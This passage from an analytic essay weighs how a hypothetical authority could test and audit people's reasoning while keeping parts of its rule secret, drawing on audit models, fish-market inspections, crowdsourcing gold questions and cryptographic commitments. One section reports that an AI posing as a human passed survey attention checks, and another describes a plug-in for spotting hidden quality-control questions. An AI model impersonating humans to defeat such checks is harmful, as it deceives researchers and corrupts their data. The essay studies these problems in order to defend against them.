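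Coaching for a public test may also teach people to reason better, which an answer key cannot do. And the authority can find out what coaches teach and offer the same lessons free, whereas it can't correct for a leak it hasn't noticed. But a public rule is fairer only if free practice gives people most of what coaching does. If practice did nothing and coaching raised the richest 100 from 0.4 to 1.0, they would hold 22% of the weight from the first vote, even without a leak.

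## Can a public rule be protected by unannounced tests and audits?

Publishing the rule makes it harder for operators to abuse, but it also shows Ben what to fake. Tax authorities face a similar problem. They publish rates, deductions and penalties but hide which returns they will check. A weighting authority could likewise publish its aim, criterion, formula and penalties but hide which arguments it will use in its tests, when it will test people and whose scores it will audit. An audit here means a closer check of some people's scores, not an outside inspection of the operators. Kant's test permits these secrets, but they deter faking only if people who fake run a serious risk of losing something.

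### How often would auditors have to catch people?

Ben's honest weight is 0.2, and cramming raises it to 0.6. Suppose that auditors who catch him cut his weight to 0 for the next vote, and let *p* be the chance that they catch him. Then

average weight from faking = 0.6 × (1 − *p*)

This is more than his honest 0.2 unless *p* is at least 2/3. If the effort of cramming is as bad for Ben as losing 0.1 of weight, he gains from faking only when 0.6 × (1 − *p*) − 0.1 is more than 0.2, so a chance of 1/2 is enough to deter him.

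Both figures are far higher than a tax authority needs. In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, a government can save money on policing by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. Someone who could gain $1,000 from a false tax return has no reason to file one if there is a 1% chance of having to repay the money and pay a $100,000 fine. Ben's weight can't fall below zero, so his penalty can't be made large enough to make up for rare checks.

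*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) includes a similar limit in its model of published scoring rules with audits. To deter faking in the model, the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from detection must at least equal the gain from faking. Ben would gain 0.4 by faking and, if detected, lose the 0.6 he was trying to get, so the chance of detection must again be at least 2/3. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti note that without a cap on penalties, extremely rare audits could deter people just as well.

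The chance needed to deter Ben changes a great deal with the details of the rule.

| Change to the example | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Faking costs Ben effort worth 0.1 | 50% |
| Ben's honest weight is 0.05 | 92% |
| Everyone keeps a minimum weight of 0.1 | 80% |
| Auditors correct Ben's weight to 0.2 without a penalty | 100% |
| Ben loses his weight for ten votes instead of one | 17% |

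People who would get the lowest weights without faking are the hardest to deter, because they have the least to lose if caught. A guaranteed minimum weight might protect people's self-respect, but it also weakens the penalty. If auditors only correct false scores, a person who can fake effortlessly loses nothing by trying.

A long suspension may be the least expensive deterrent, but it would also silence any honest person the auditors wrongly caught. It would deter Ben only if he cares about votes that may be years away. The authority could fine people instead, but a fine large enough to deter a rich campaigner could ruin an honest person with a low income.

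These figures assume that Ben values every bit of weight equally, as he might in a large electorate. In his group of three, the weight of 0.2 he would get by being honest gives him no power. If he only wants to block Ana and loses nothing by faking, even a 99% chance of detection won't deter him. The audits would still catch and stop him most of the time.

### Whom to audit

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies agencies that allocate help based partly on what people say about themselves. For example, a homeless person's priority for housing might depend on their reported history of drug use. The agency publishes its scoring formula and its audit policy. People report their circumstances, and the agency checks a limited number of these reports. Anyone it catches lying loses the help and pays a fine.

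If everyone above a cutoff gets help, the best policy is to always check any report that cannot be true, and to give everyone else who could have gained by lying the same chance of being checked. If the agency checked some lies less often, people would choose those lies. The agency sees only what people report, so it can't concentrate on those with the most to gain, and has to treat each suspicious report as if it came from the least qualified person who could have made it.

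This rule would suit a weighting authority that gives full weight to everyone above a cutoff. If weight instead rises with the score, a higher claim gains more weight and needs more checks. To deter someone whose honest weight is 0.2, the chance of detection has to be 50% for a claim of 0.4, 67% for 0.6 and 80% for 1.0. The authority could publish these rates and hide only the names of the people it will check. But honest people with high scores, such as Ana, would face the most checks.

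Audits can also change how people prepare. In an example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate their assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if the lender detects the lie. With a 5% chance of detection, lying costs 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance, it costs 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential, even though the scoring formula is the same. Frequent audits might similarly lead Ben to learn to spot bad arguments instead of memorising the answer key, provided that learning this takes a reasonable amount of work.

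### Catching the wrong people

A tax auditor can check a return against bank records, but there are no comparable records for checking Ben's score, so the obvious audit is a supervised retest on arguments he has never seen. The retest should lower Ben's score but not Ana's, though luck affects both results.

Suppose auditors retest people who scored 0.6 and treat a retest score of 0.3 or less as proof of faking. The figures below hold if each argument moves Ana and Ben with the same probability as before and Ben responds honestly on the retest.

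| Retest | Chance of catching Ben | Chance of wrongly catching Ana | Share of high scorers to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 arguments | 76% | 9% | 88% |
| 20 arguments, with a second retest for anyone who fails | 57% | under 1% | even 100% is not enough |
| 80 arguments | 85% | about 0.1% | 78% |

With the short retest, the authority has to audit 88% of high scorers to have a two-thirds chance of catching Ben (0.88 × 0.76 ≈ 0.67). About 8% of people like Ana would then lose all their weight at every vote. Letting people who fail take another short retest nearly solves that problem, but it also gives Ben a second chance, and the audits no longer deter him. A longer retest is much better on both counts, though 80 arguments might take most of a day.

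If audits deter all faking, everyone they flag is innocent, so the number of people flagged is a poor measure of the audits' success. A fall in someone's score isn't always a sign of faking either. People with very high scores have usually been a little lucky, so their scores tend to fall on a retest even if they did nothing wrong.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti model audits that sometimes accuse honest people, and find that the best amount of auditing is just enough to deter gaming. They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, whereas a planner who cares about everyone's welfare prefers the reverse. The operators of a weighting rule would be in the firm's position unless false accusations hurt them too.

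People whom the auditors accuse would need a way to appeal that doesn't just depend on luck. Ana might show that she was ill on the day, or that the auditors misclassified an argument. She could hardly prove that she had not faked her original score, so the authority should have to prove that she did. If her weight stays at 0 until the appeal ends, the vote may be over before she wins. But if people keep their weight while they appeal, Ben can appeal just to keep his through the vote. The simplest solution is to finish audits and appeals before each vote, which requires testing people well in advance.

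### Surprise inspections in fish markets and hospitals

How well unannounced checks work depends on whether people can hide what they are doing and whether they have a reason to. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) gives more detail on the Chilean experiment in which inspectors enforced a September ban on selling hake. The experiment covered 106 groups of vendors, each moving between several street markets during the week. Inspectors visited 83 groups, 39 on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

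Predictable visits reduced the share of stalls where mystery shoppers could buy hake by 6 percentage points, too small a drop to distinguish from no effect. Unpredictable visits reduced it by 19 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). The evidence that frequent visits backfired is weaker. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points and more frequent ones by 7, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28). In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, frequent visits also do better in the long run, once vendors have stopped learning new tricks. A weighting authority should therefore not conclude from a one-month experiment that it ought to test people rarely.

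Vendors learned when inspectors would come and which excuses they would accept. Groups of vendors that inspectors always visited at the same market seem to have moved their illegal sales to their other markets. After four visits, nearly every stall that still sold hake either hid it or claimed to have frozen it before the ban. Inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who claimed the fish was frozen, though many vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that it was fresh. Some vendors in uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of inspected ones also began hiding fish or claiming it was frozen, which suggests that the tricks spread by word of mouth.

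Unpredictable timing helped because it stopped vendors from planning around the visits, but it made no difference when inspectors accepted an excuse that was easy to make. Surprise would likewise not help examiners who gave people credit for saying "that's a fair point", because people can say it at any time.

A randomised trial in Denmark found no benefit from inspecting hospitals unannounced. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) compared unannounced and announced inspections of public hospitals for accreditation, which certifies that hospitals meet national standards. Critics of announced inspections said that hospitals put on a show for them. Of Denmark's 30 public hospitals, 23 took part, 12 with unannounced inspections and 11 with announced ones. Teams of a doctor and a nurse spent two days at each hospital, checking up to 113 indicators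 in every department they visited.

The researchers expected inspectors to find problems in 5% of checks at hospitals with announced inspections and 10% at those with unannounced ones. In 16,202 checks, the actual figures were 3.5% and 4.0%. After adjustment, the rate was 0.6 percentage points higher for unannounced inspections, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

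This is good evidence that surprise made little difference in that trial, but the hospitals had almost nothing to gain from preparing specially for an inspection. The results were not published and could not affect a hospital's accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues suggest that managers who knew the date may have done nothing to prepare. Both groups were also doing so well that special preparation could hardly have improved their results. An earlier Australian pilot study, which Ehlers and colleagues cite, suggested that more organisations would fail if inspectors gave them only short notice.

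The trial also tested only whether surprise inspections *detect* more problems. It couldn't test whether the possibility of a surprise inspection keeps hospitals at their best all year, because the researchers led every hospital to expect an announced visit. Inspectors visited the surprise group about three months before the date those hospitals expected. People under a weighting rule with openly adopted surprise tests would be more like the Chilean vendors than the Danish hospitals, in that they would know a test could come at any time and would have influence to lose.

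### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Risk analysts already weight people by their answers to test questions. In the method Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), experts estimate something nobody knows, such as how often a type of valve will fail. They also answer seed questions from the same field, often about ten. The analysts know the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't.

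For each question, an expert gives a range and a best guess. Cooke's method then scores the expert on calibration and information. Calibration measures whether the true answers fall inside the expert's ranges as often as they should. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, because a very wide range, such as zero to a million valve failures a year, can contain the true answer without being useful. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but it drops to zero if calibration is too poor.

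Suppose an expert gives ten ranges and is 90% sure of each, but only four contain the true answer. Someone whose ranges were right 90% of the time would do that badly only about once in 7,000 sets of ten. The expert is almost certainly overconfident and would get little or no weight.

The method is close to an ideal form of the compromise, since only the answers to the seed questions are secret, and only temporarily. The formula is public, and experts can know which questions are seeds, because this doesn't tell them the answers. Cooke designed the scoring so that, over many questions, experts can expect the most weight by stating what they really believe. After the exercise, the analysts can publish the answers so that experts can check their own scores.

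However, seed questions need answers that everybody will accept, and disputes about values have no such answers. A weighting authority could come closer by testing how people respond to evidence. It might ask Ben how many jobs a new factory will create, show him some studies, ask him again, and check a year later whether the studies moved him in the right direction. This would measure responsiveness to factual reasons without anyone having to classify arguments as sound or unsound. But it would fail to identify someone like Tony, who is blind to certain moral reasons.

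### Planted questions and how workers find them

Companies that pay people online to label data also mix questions with known answers, usually called gold questions, into the ordinary work. They stop using workers who get too many wrong. For workers who compare language models' responses, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using comparisons whose answer is highly certain as the gold questions. A weighting authority that chose its test questions this way would again leave out contested questions about values.

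Unlike seed questions, gold questions work best when workers can't recognise them, because workers who recognise them may answer the other questions carelessly. But a company usually has few gold questions and shows them to many people, so they recur more often than ordinary ones. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) points out that workers can therefore identify them by comparing assignments.

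Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a system that does this automatically. A browser plug-in sends an anonymous fingerprint of each question to a shared server, which counts how often each question has appeared and warns workers about likely gold questions. They simulated its effect using records of 76,183 real judgements about political texts, in which about 4% of the questions were gold. If all 230 workers had colluded, answering carefully only when the plug-in told them to, they would have saved about half their time. Their measured accuracy would have fallen by only 4% and stayed above the 70% they needed to keep working. If only a tenth of workers had colluded, the time saved would have been negligible.

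Ben could join a similar scheme if the authority hid its test arguments among ordinary political discussion. A party with thousands of members could collect the arguments its members had seen and tell them which ones kept recurring. A large published pool avoids this weakness because the test arguments are already public. Another solution, which *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* proposes for online work, is to check a random sample of people's real work instead of planting questions. Reviewers could examine a random few of Ben's contributions to a public debate, and since any of them might count, he would have to take care over all of them. But the reviewers would have to judge contributions that have no agreed answer, so their own opinions could affect his score.

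Real workers did not behave as the simulation assumed when Checco and colleagues gave them a working plug-in. In an experiment with 244 people who classified customer reviews of clothes and shoes, the plug-in showed one group which questions were gold. That group averaged 87.3% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for people without the plug-in, and took about the same time. They spent longer on the gold questions but did no worse on the others. Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing which questions counted may have reduced stress. But the workers knew that the people running the task had supplied the plug-in, and workers who secretly installed one to save time might behave differently.

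Openly marked tests have also worked well in other studies. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, asked workers to draw boxes around the faces in photographs. They tried five standard ways of improving quality, including bonuses, extra pay for harder photographs and splitting the task into smaller ones. Only visible gold questions, which told workers how accurate they had been, improved quality. The best version tested workers at the start and throughout the job, with warnings and bonuses, and raised accuracy by 7.5% compared with no visible gold.

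Visible tests probably helped because the feedback taught people the job. Drawing a box around a face is much easier to teach and mark than weighing an argument, so the benefit could be smaller for a responsiveness test. Still, an authority that wants people to reason better has a reason to give them plenty of open practice with feedback, and to use hidden questions only when it measures their weights.

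### Tests that an AI can take

Survey researchers use attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree", to identify people who aren't reading the questions. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested whether an AI system posing as a human respondent could pass such checks. The system passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials.

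Researchers disagree about whether many survey responses come from AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, researchers found signs of non-human text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. The figure was about 16% for another 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and those looked more like crude older bots than modern AI. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that Westwood overstates the danger, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

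People also cheat without AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social media groups whose members buy and sell worker identification numbers and share advice on getting into paid surveys.

A weighting authority should worry more about what AI can do than about how often people currently use it to cheat in surveys. People would have a much stronger motive to cheat on a test that determines their political influence than on a survey that might pay a few dollars. If the authority sent an unannounced test to Ben's phone, he could pass the questions to an AI and copy its answers. The lack of warning would not stop him, because the AI needs no time to prepare. The authority would have to test people in person, check their identity and keep them away from their devices.

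### Trust, privacy and consent

Supervised surprise tests would intrude on people's lives far more than online ones. An official who turns up without warning may find Ben at work or looking after a sick parent. If he forfeits his weight by missing the test, the rule penalises people with little control over their time, but if he can postpone the test, he gets time to prepare.

If the pool of arguments is large, postponing a test may do little harm, because Ben could not memorise the pool in a few days. The authority could therefore let people book a supervised test at a convenient time and keep only the selection of arguments secret. Surprise timing matters more when people can improve their behaviour at short notice, as the fish vendors could by clearing their stalls.

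People can adjust some of their behaviour in a reasoning test just as quickly. Ben might concede points graciously whenever an examiner is present but never at home. To catch this, the authority would need something like Chile's mystery shoppers, perhaps strangers who start an argument with Ben in a café and report how he responds. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak never told the government which vendors their shoppers had caught, to protect the vendors' privacy. A weighting authority could not offer that protection, because it would need the results to score individuals. Once people knew about such checks, Ben would have reason to treat anyone who disagreed with him as a possible examiner, and to perform open-mindedness instead of saying what he thought.

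There is little evidence on how ordinary surprise tests affect trust. Ehlers and colleagues report that hospital managers and staff gave positive feedback on the unannounced visits. But Danish doctors had already complained that accreditation took time away from patients, and according to *Attitudes towards accreditation among hospital employees in Denmark* (2017), negative attitudes led the government to abolish it in 2015. The complaints were about the burden of the whole system, so they are not evidence against surprise visits in particular. Checco and colleagues criticize hidden tests as part of an unequal relationship in which companies monitor workers and have full control over judging their work. They want quality control to depend more on trust.

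Citizens can approve a policy of unannounced tests in a vote with equal weights, and the authority need not mislead them about dates the way the Danish researchers misled the hospitals. Individual consent is harder to get. If Ben loses his influence by refusing the test, he is under heavy pressure to agree. If people who refuse receive the average weight instead, anyone below the average gains by refusing. The average for Ana, Ben and Cem is about 0.33, so Ben and Cem, with 0.2 each, would both do better by refusing. The authority could make testing voluntary by giving refusers a low but guaranteed weight, but this also reduces what fakers can lose. If everyone were sure of at least 0.2, Ben would risk only wasted effort by faking, and the authority would have to rely on catching him.

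## Which parts of a rule can be withheld, from whom and for how long?

Audits and tests work badly if the people being examined know exactly what will be checked, so even an authority that publishes its rule has to withhold something. It might publish the criterion but hide the answers, show inspectors what it hides from voters, or publish the whole test once it is over.

### Three questions about each part

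The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that governments and companies exaggerate how often disclosure leads to gaming. They would test such claims by asking three questions:

1. How closely do the signs that a rule measures track what matters?
2. How easily can people alter those signs?
3. Do the alterations lead to wrong decisions?

An employer choosing a supervisor could ask each candidate, "Would you work hard if I promoted you?" The answer wouldn't help the employer choose, because anyone can say yes. Suppose instead that an employer prefers tall applicants for a job stocking shelves. A short applicant who learns this can't grow, but can point out that short people reach the lower shelves more easily. Publishing the preference therefore lets applicants raise a good objection without giving them a way to cheat.

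The third question matters because fooling a rule sometimes corrects its mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a parole board that wants to keep violent people in prison but uses a program that predicts rearrest for any offence. A prisoner who would never hurt anyone, but might be rearrested over drugs, gets parole by lying about an addiction. The program misjudged the prisoner's risk of rearrest, but the board made the decision it wanted. Similarly, if the answer key wrongly marked a good argument as unsound, Ben could get a weight closer to the one he deserves by pretending to reject the argument.

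For the twenty-argument score, the three questions give these results:

| Part | How closely does it track good reasoning? | How easily can people use it? | Would that produce wrong weights? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | It reveals no particular sign | They can't | No | Publish |
| Criterion | Fairly closely, since good reasoners resist bad arguments | Conceding points is easy, but spotting new flaws is hard | Only if people put on the behaviour | Publish |
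| Formula | As closely as the criterion | It shows which behaviour pays best | Seldom, with only two parts | Publish |
| Test content | Loosely, since memory is enough to pass | Very easily: 20 arguments take five hours to memorise | Yes | Hide the selection until the test |
| Timing and selection | Loosely, if people can behave well for a day | Easily for everyday conduct, hardly at all for a supervised test on unseen arguments | Yes, for everyday conduct | Hide dates only for checks on everyday conduct, and publish how often testers select each group |
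| Own score | Loosely, since it shows which tactics worked | Slowly alone, faster in a group | Sometimes | Tell only the person |

Cofone and Strandburg would be more willing to hide part of the formula. They suggest that operators can often publish the list of features but keep each weight secret, as banks and credit bureaus do. This works well when people can't guess whether a feature helps or hurts, like the Kenyans who thought that rich people send a lot of texts. Secret weights would achieve little here, because anyone who reads the criterion knows that accepting sound arguments helps and accepting unsound ones hurts. They would mainly prevent people from arguing that the penalty for gullibility is too heavy.

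They also recommend replacing weak signs instead of hiding them. A software company that judges applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines has good reason to keep that secret. If it switches to grades in software engineering, it can publish the change, since the easiest way to get good grades is usually to learn the subject. A weighting authority that fears everyone will start saying "that's a fair point" should likewise stop rewarding the phrase.

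### One rule for the public and another for officials

An authority might instead give the public and its examiners different instructions. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), the legal theorist Dan-Cohen develops Bentham's observation that a law against stealing and a law telling judges to punish thieves address different people. Dan-Cohen calls rules that guide the public "conduct rules" and rules that guide officials "decision rules". He imagines the two groups in separate soundproof rooms, a condition he calls "acoustic separation".

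His main example is duress, the defence that someone committed a crime only because of a threat. If everyone knows about the defence, some people may give in to threats they could have resisted. If the law abolishes the defence, judges have to punish people for doing what the judges might have done themselves. With soundproof rooms, the public would hear only that the crime is forbidden, and the judges would hear that they should acquit anyone who acted under duress.

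Real legal systems have no such rooms, but Dan-Cohen thinks they achieve some separation, partly because few people read judicial opinions. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) describes how judges could use this. A judge could state boldly in an opinion that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excuse an ignorant defendant in technical language that only lawyers would understand.

A weighting authority could tell the public to judge every argument on its merits and give its examiners detailed marking instructions. Such separation is easier to defend in the case of duress, because the secret rule is more lenient than the public one and, as Dan-Cohen says, nobody is likely to complain about escaping an expected punishment. But secret marking instructions could be harsher than the public advice. If Ben weighs every argument honestly, as he was told to, and loses influence because the examiners mark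 down his conclusion, he has a complaint that a defendant acquitted because of duress doesn't have.

Separation can also become plain deception. *The Transparency Tax* (Woods, 2018) recounts an extreme example from Bentham, in which lawmakers want people to fear hanging but find executions repugnant. They announce that they will hang criminals, then secretly send the convicts into hiding. Dan-Cohen, who doesn't endorse every use of separation, concludes that it is compatible with the rule of law but exposes moral dilemmas the law can't escape.

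The legal scholar Singer (1986), in *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, replies that the decision rules would leak to the wrong people. Jurors have to learn the rules and then return to private life. Officials know them and are also subject to the criminal law. Professional criminals learn a little more each time the state prosecutes them, and they tell other prisoners. Singer predicts a society in which officials and habitual criminals know the lenient rules, while most law-abiding people know only the harsh ones.

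Dan-Cohen proposes that people who commit a crime because they know about a defence should usually be unable to use it. Singer objects that courts could rarely prove such reliance, so they would deny the defence to anyone who knew about it. A professor of criminal law who raised a student's grade under threat of death would then go to prison because she already knew about the defence of duress.

Secret marking instructions would leak just as unevenly. The authority could disqualify anyone who knows the instructions, but it would have trouble telling a person who had seen them from one who reasons well. Separation seems acceptable when two conditions are met. The examiners' instructions must only fill in details of the public rule, as a marking scheme does for a school exam, and the authority must disclose that the instructions exist, as second-order publicity requires. Separation isn't acceptable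 when the instructions contradict what the public has heard.

### Announcing several possible rules

An authority can also narrow down the possible rules without revealing which one it uses. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of disclosure. People start with shared beliefs about which rule the operators use. The operators then announce a set of candidate rules, which must include the real one. People discard the other rules and decide whether faking is still worth the effort. A technology company does something like this when it tells applicants that an interview will cover lists and binary trees (two ways of organising data), and so does a lender that says it ignores collateral.

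Suppose again that honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that people with at least 0.5 deserve full weight. Full weight is worth 1 to everyone, and faking a score 0.1 higher takes 0.1 in effort, so almost everyone would fake their way past any cutoff the authority published. The authority uses a cutoff of 1.0, but people think there is a 50% chance that it is 0.2, a 25% chance that it is 0.4, and a 25% chance that it is 1.0.

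| What the authority says | Who reaches 1.0 | Share of people with the wrong weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | those above 0.75 | 25% |
| "The cutoff is 0.4 or 1.0" | those above 0.5 | 0% |
| "The cutoff is 1.0" | almost everyone | 50% |

After the middle announcement, people give each cutoff a 50% chance. Someone at 0.4 would have to move up 0.6 to reach 1.0, which isn't worth an extra 50% chance of full weight. Someone with an honest 0.6 would have to move up only 0.4 for the same gain, so that person goes on to 1.0. If the authority says nothing, the last step adds only a 25% chance, so many people who deserve full weight don't take it.

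Cohen and colleagues give a similar example on a scale from 0 to 2, where people who know the cutoff is 2 get the right result only 55% of the time. If people instead think there is a 90% chance that the cutoff is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, and the operators confirm only that it is one of the two, everybody gets the right result. The operators tell people nothing new, since people already believed it was one of those two.

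The announcements in both examples are true, but they work because people believe an easier cutoff may be in use. After a few votes, people would notice that nobody with a score of 0.4 ever gets full weight. The authority also has to know what people believe, and choosing the best set can be computationally hard (NP-hard) when those beliefs can take any form. Cohen and colleagues find efficient methods for the simpler case in which people consider all candidates equally likely.

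Announcing a set of possible rules is easier to defend if the authority will actually draw one of them at random. Ben can then object to any of them in advance, and nobody is relying on his being mistaken. An authority can also safely disclose what it ignores, such as accent, schooling and party membership. This gives people nothing to fake, and outsiders can check whether the authority really ignores these things.

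### Blurred scores and personal explanations

People can learn about a hidden rule from their own results, so an authority might blur the results it shows them. Reddit has done this with votes. According to a 2014 description that Cofone and Strandburg quote, the site published its code except for the "vote fuzzing" part, which it hid to protect its voting system from spam programs.

Suppose the authority uses Ben's exact score to set his weight but adds random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to the score it shows him. If a new tactic raises his score by 0.1, he would need about 32 results with the tactic and 32 without it to distinguish the gain from the random error. Collecting those results could take him decades, but a party with 64 members could do it in one round of testing. Blurring the displayed scores therefore stops individuals from learning the rule but barely slows organised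 groups.

It also prevents Ben from noticing a mistake in his score. He would need a right to an independent check of the exact figure, and he would have to suspect a mistake before he could use that right.

Another option is to tell each person what would have changed their result. Shao and colleagues mention earlier research on such "counterfactual explanations" as a substitute for publishing the rule. Ben's might read, "You would have scored 0.5 if you had rejected arguments 4, 11 and 17." That would let him dispute how the testers classified argument 11. But if each explanation revealed the classification of three random arguments from a secret pool of 400, about 300 people could learn 90% of the key by comparing notes.

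The authority could describe the type of mistake instead: "Twice you accepted that one thing caused another just because it happened first." Ben can act on this advice only by learning to spot the mistake, which would be a real improvement. However, he can't tell whether the testers were right about the particular arguments. The authority could send the general explanation straight away and the specific one once it has finished using those arguments.

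### Publishing after the test

Many secrets are needed only for a while. Woods proposes "sunrise provisions", which commit officials to revealing more over time. The delay has to be short enough for people to use what they learn. In 2013, the leaders of a US tax reform effort promised senators that their suggestions would stay secret for 50 years, by which time hardly anyone could have held them to account.

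A weighting authority could publish the arguments and the key after the test but before the vote. For instance, it could test people in March, publish in April, hear objections in May, and hold the vote in June. If reviewers agreed that an argument was misclassified, the authority would drop it and rescore everyone before anybody lost influence. Publishing only after the vote would help with the next decision but would be too late for the one Ben had lost.

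This schedule requires new arguments for every test, since people will study the old ones. Writing them adds expense, but the old arguments would make good practice material. The authority would also have to test everyone at about the same time or give later groups different arguments. An emergency vote couldn't wait three months, so the authority would need a fallback, such as equal weights.

Publishing old tests is much safer than publishing only old rules. Shao and colleagues give the example of universities that publish past admission cutoffs, which can mislead applicants if the rule has since changed. If the criterion and formula are public and stay the same, people know what counts now, and old tests show them how the authority applies the rule.

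An authority could also publish its criterion and then score only what people did *before* publication. It might examine the arguments Ben made at public meetings last year, which he can no longer improve. This would prevent most gaming the first time, as long as the criterion didn't leak and people couldn't edit the records. It has three serious drawbacks:

- Ben never had a chance to choose his behaviour in light of the rule, much as if a legislature had fined him for something that was legal when he did it.
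- Cem may have said nothing at public meetings because he works in the evenings, so the authority would have little to go on.
- By the next vote, everyone will know the criterion and behave accordingly.

The authority could avoid the last problem by inventing a new criterion for every vote, but people would then never know what standard applied to them. Retrospective scoring is more useful as a check for gaming. If people's scores rise sharply after the authority publishes its criterion, but they argue no better on topics the test doesn't cover, gaming is a likely explanation.

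### Inspectors who can see everything

Somebody outside the authority should check the key before people take the test, in case it contains a serious mistake. Woods points to people who already see secrets on others' behalf. Inspectors general review secret programmes inside the American government, judges read sensitive documents in private, and company directors see trade secrets that shareholders don't. Woods also warns that such safeguards may fail, or even lead people to trust an organisation that doesn't deserve it.

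Inspectors of a weighting rule must be able to remove arguments. They would also need time to read every item in the key, because a sample could miss an important error. If 20 of 400 arguments were misclassified, an inspector who read a random 50 would have a 94% chance of finding at least one of them. But if the only misclassified argument was the one that mattered most to Ben's side, the chance of finding it would be 12.5%.

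Inspectors who have read the key can't fairly take the test. The authority could give them the average weight for that vote, which wouldn't reward them for what they know. Dan-Cohen raises a related problem with his soundproof rooms. Officials will eventually rejoin the public, and he wonders whether they would need a device that made them forget the rules. Publishing each key soon after its test would be easier, because the inspectors would then no longer know anything secret.

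The inspectors could report publicly how many arguments they removed without saying which ones. The number would be some evidence of the key's quality, though a low number could mean either that the key was good or that the inspectors were careless. Outsiders could find out which once the authority published the key.

### Proving that nobody changed the rule

Inspectors also need to know that the key they approved is the one the operators used. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) shows how cryptography can help with this. Its aim is procedural regularity, which a summary of the work, *accountable algorithms* (2016), defines as making decisions under a rule announced in advance and applied consistently in all cases.

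The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that everyone can see but nobody can open early. The authority could make one as follows:

1. It writes the formula, the arguments and the key in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a public mathematical function that turns any file into a short code, or fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint.
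3. It publishes the fingerprint before the test.
4. After the test, it publishes the file, including the random number.
5. Anyone can run the file through the same function. If the fingerprints match, the authority hasn't changed the file.

The random number stops people from guessing the contents. If Ben knew the twenty arguments and that ten of them were sound, there would be only 184,756 possible keys. Without the random number, a computer could calculate the fingerprint of each one almost instantly and see which matched. With a long enough random number, there are far too many possibilities to try.

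The authority could still cheat by publishing several fingerprints and later opening whichever file suited it. It should therefore publish exactly one fingerprint for each vote, somewhere the authority can't delete or replace it. It should also name the date when it will open the file, and if it doesn't open the file that day, the vote should go ahead with equal weights. Otherwise the authority could keep the file secret if it disliked the contents.

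A commitment also doesn't show how the operators chose the arguments. An operator who wanted to lower Ana's score could pick arguments she usually gets wrong and then publish the fingerprint. To prevent this, the authority could commit to the whole pool first, then select the twenty by public lottery. *Accountable Algorithms* covers fair random choices, among other technical tools.

### Proving a score without revealing the key

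If the authority wants to reuse its arguments, it can't reveal them after every vote. It can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to convince people that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

Suppose the authority has published twenty digital envelopes, one for each argument, each containing the word "sound" or "unsound". Eight arguments moved Ben. The authority says that five of them were sound and three unsound, which gives him 0.2, and it wants to prove this without revealing which were which.

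1. The authority makes sealed copies of the eight envelopes and shuffles them, so that nobody can tell which copy belongs to which argument.
2. An outsider tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the authority proves that the copies have the same contents as the eight originals, without opening any of them. Some kinds of digital commitment make this possible.
4. If it lands tails, the authority opens the copies. They show five "sound" and three "unsound", but not which argument each one belongs to.
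5. The authority makes new copies and repeats the process.

If the authority is lying about the totals, either the copies don't match the originals or they contain the wrong totals. It can prepare for heads or for tails, but not for both, so it has at most a 50% chance of avoiding detection in each round. After 20 rounds, that chance is less than one in a million. The same procedure with all twenty envelopes would prove that the key contains ten sound and ten unsound arguments.

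Practical systems use more advanced mathematics and can replace the coin tosses with a calculation, so that anyone can check the proof later. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes logs that let the public verify that an organisation made all its decisions under the same policy. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar tools to court-ordered surveillance. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they have done, prove that their actions are consistent, and calculate overall statistics without revealing individual cases.

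*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* goes further, with a scheme that lets the public audit secret records against secret rules. Nobody can back-date a record, and even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal what the records contain. Such lasting secrecy would matter for a weighting authority, because people might want their answers to a test about their values to stay private for life.

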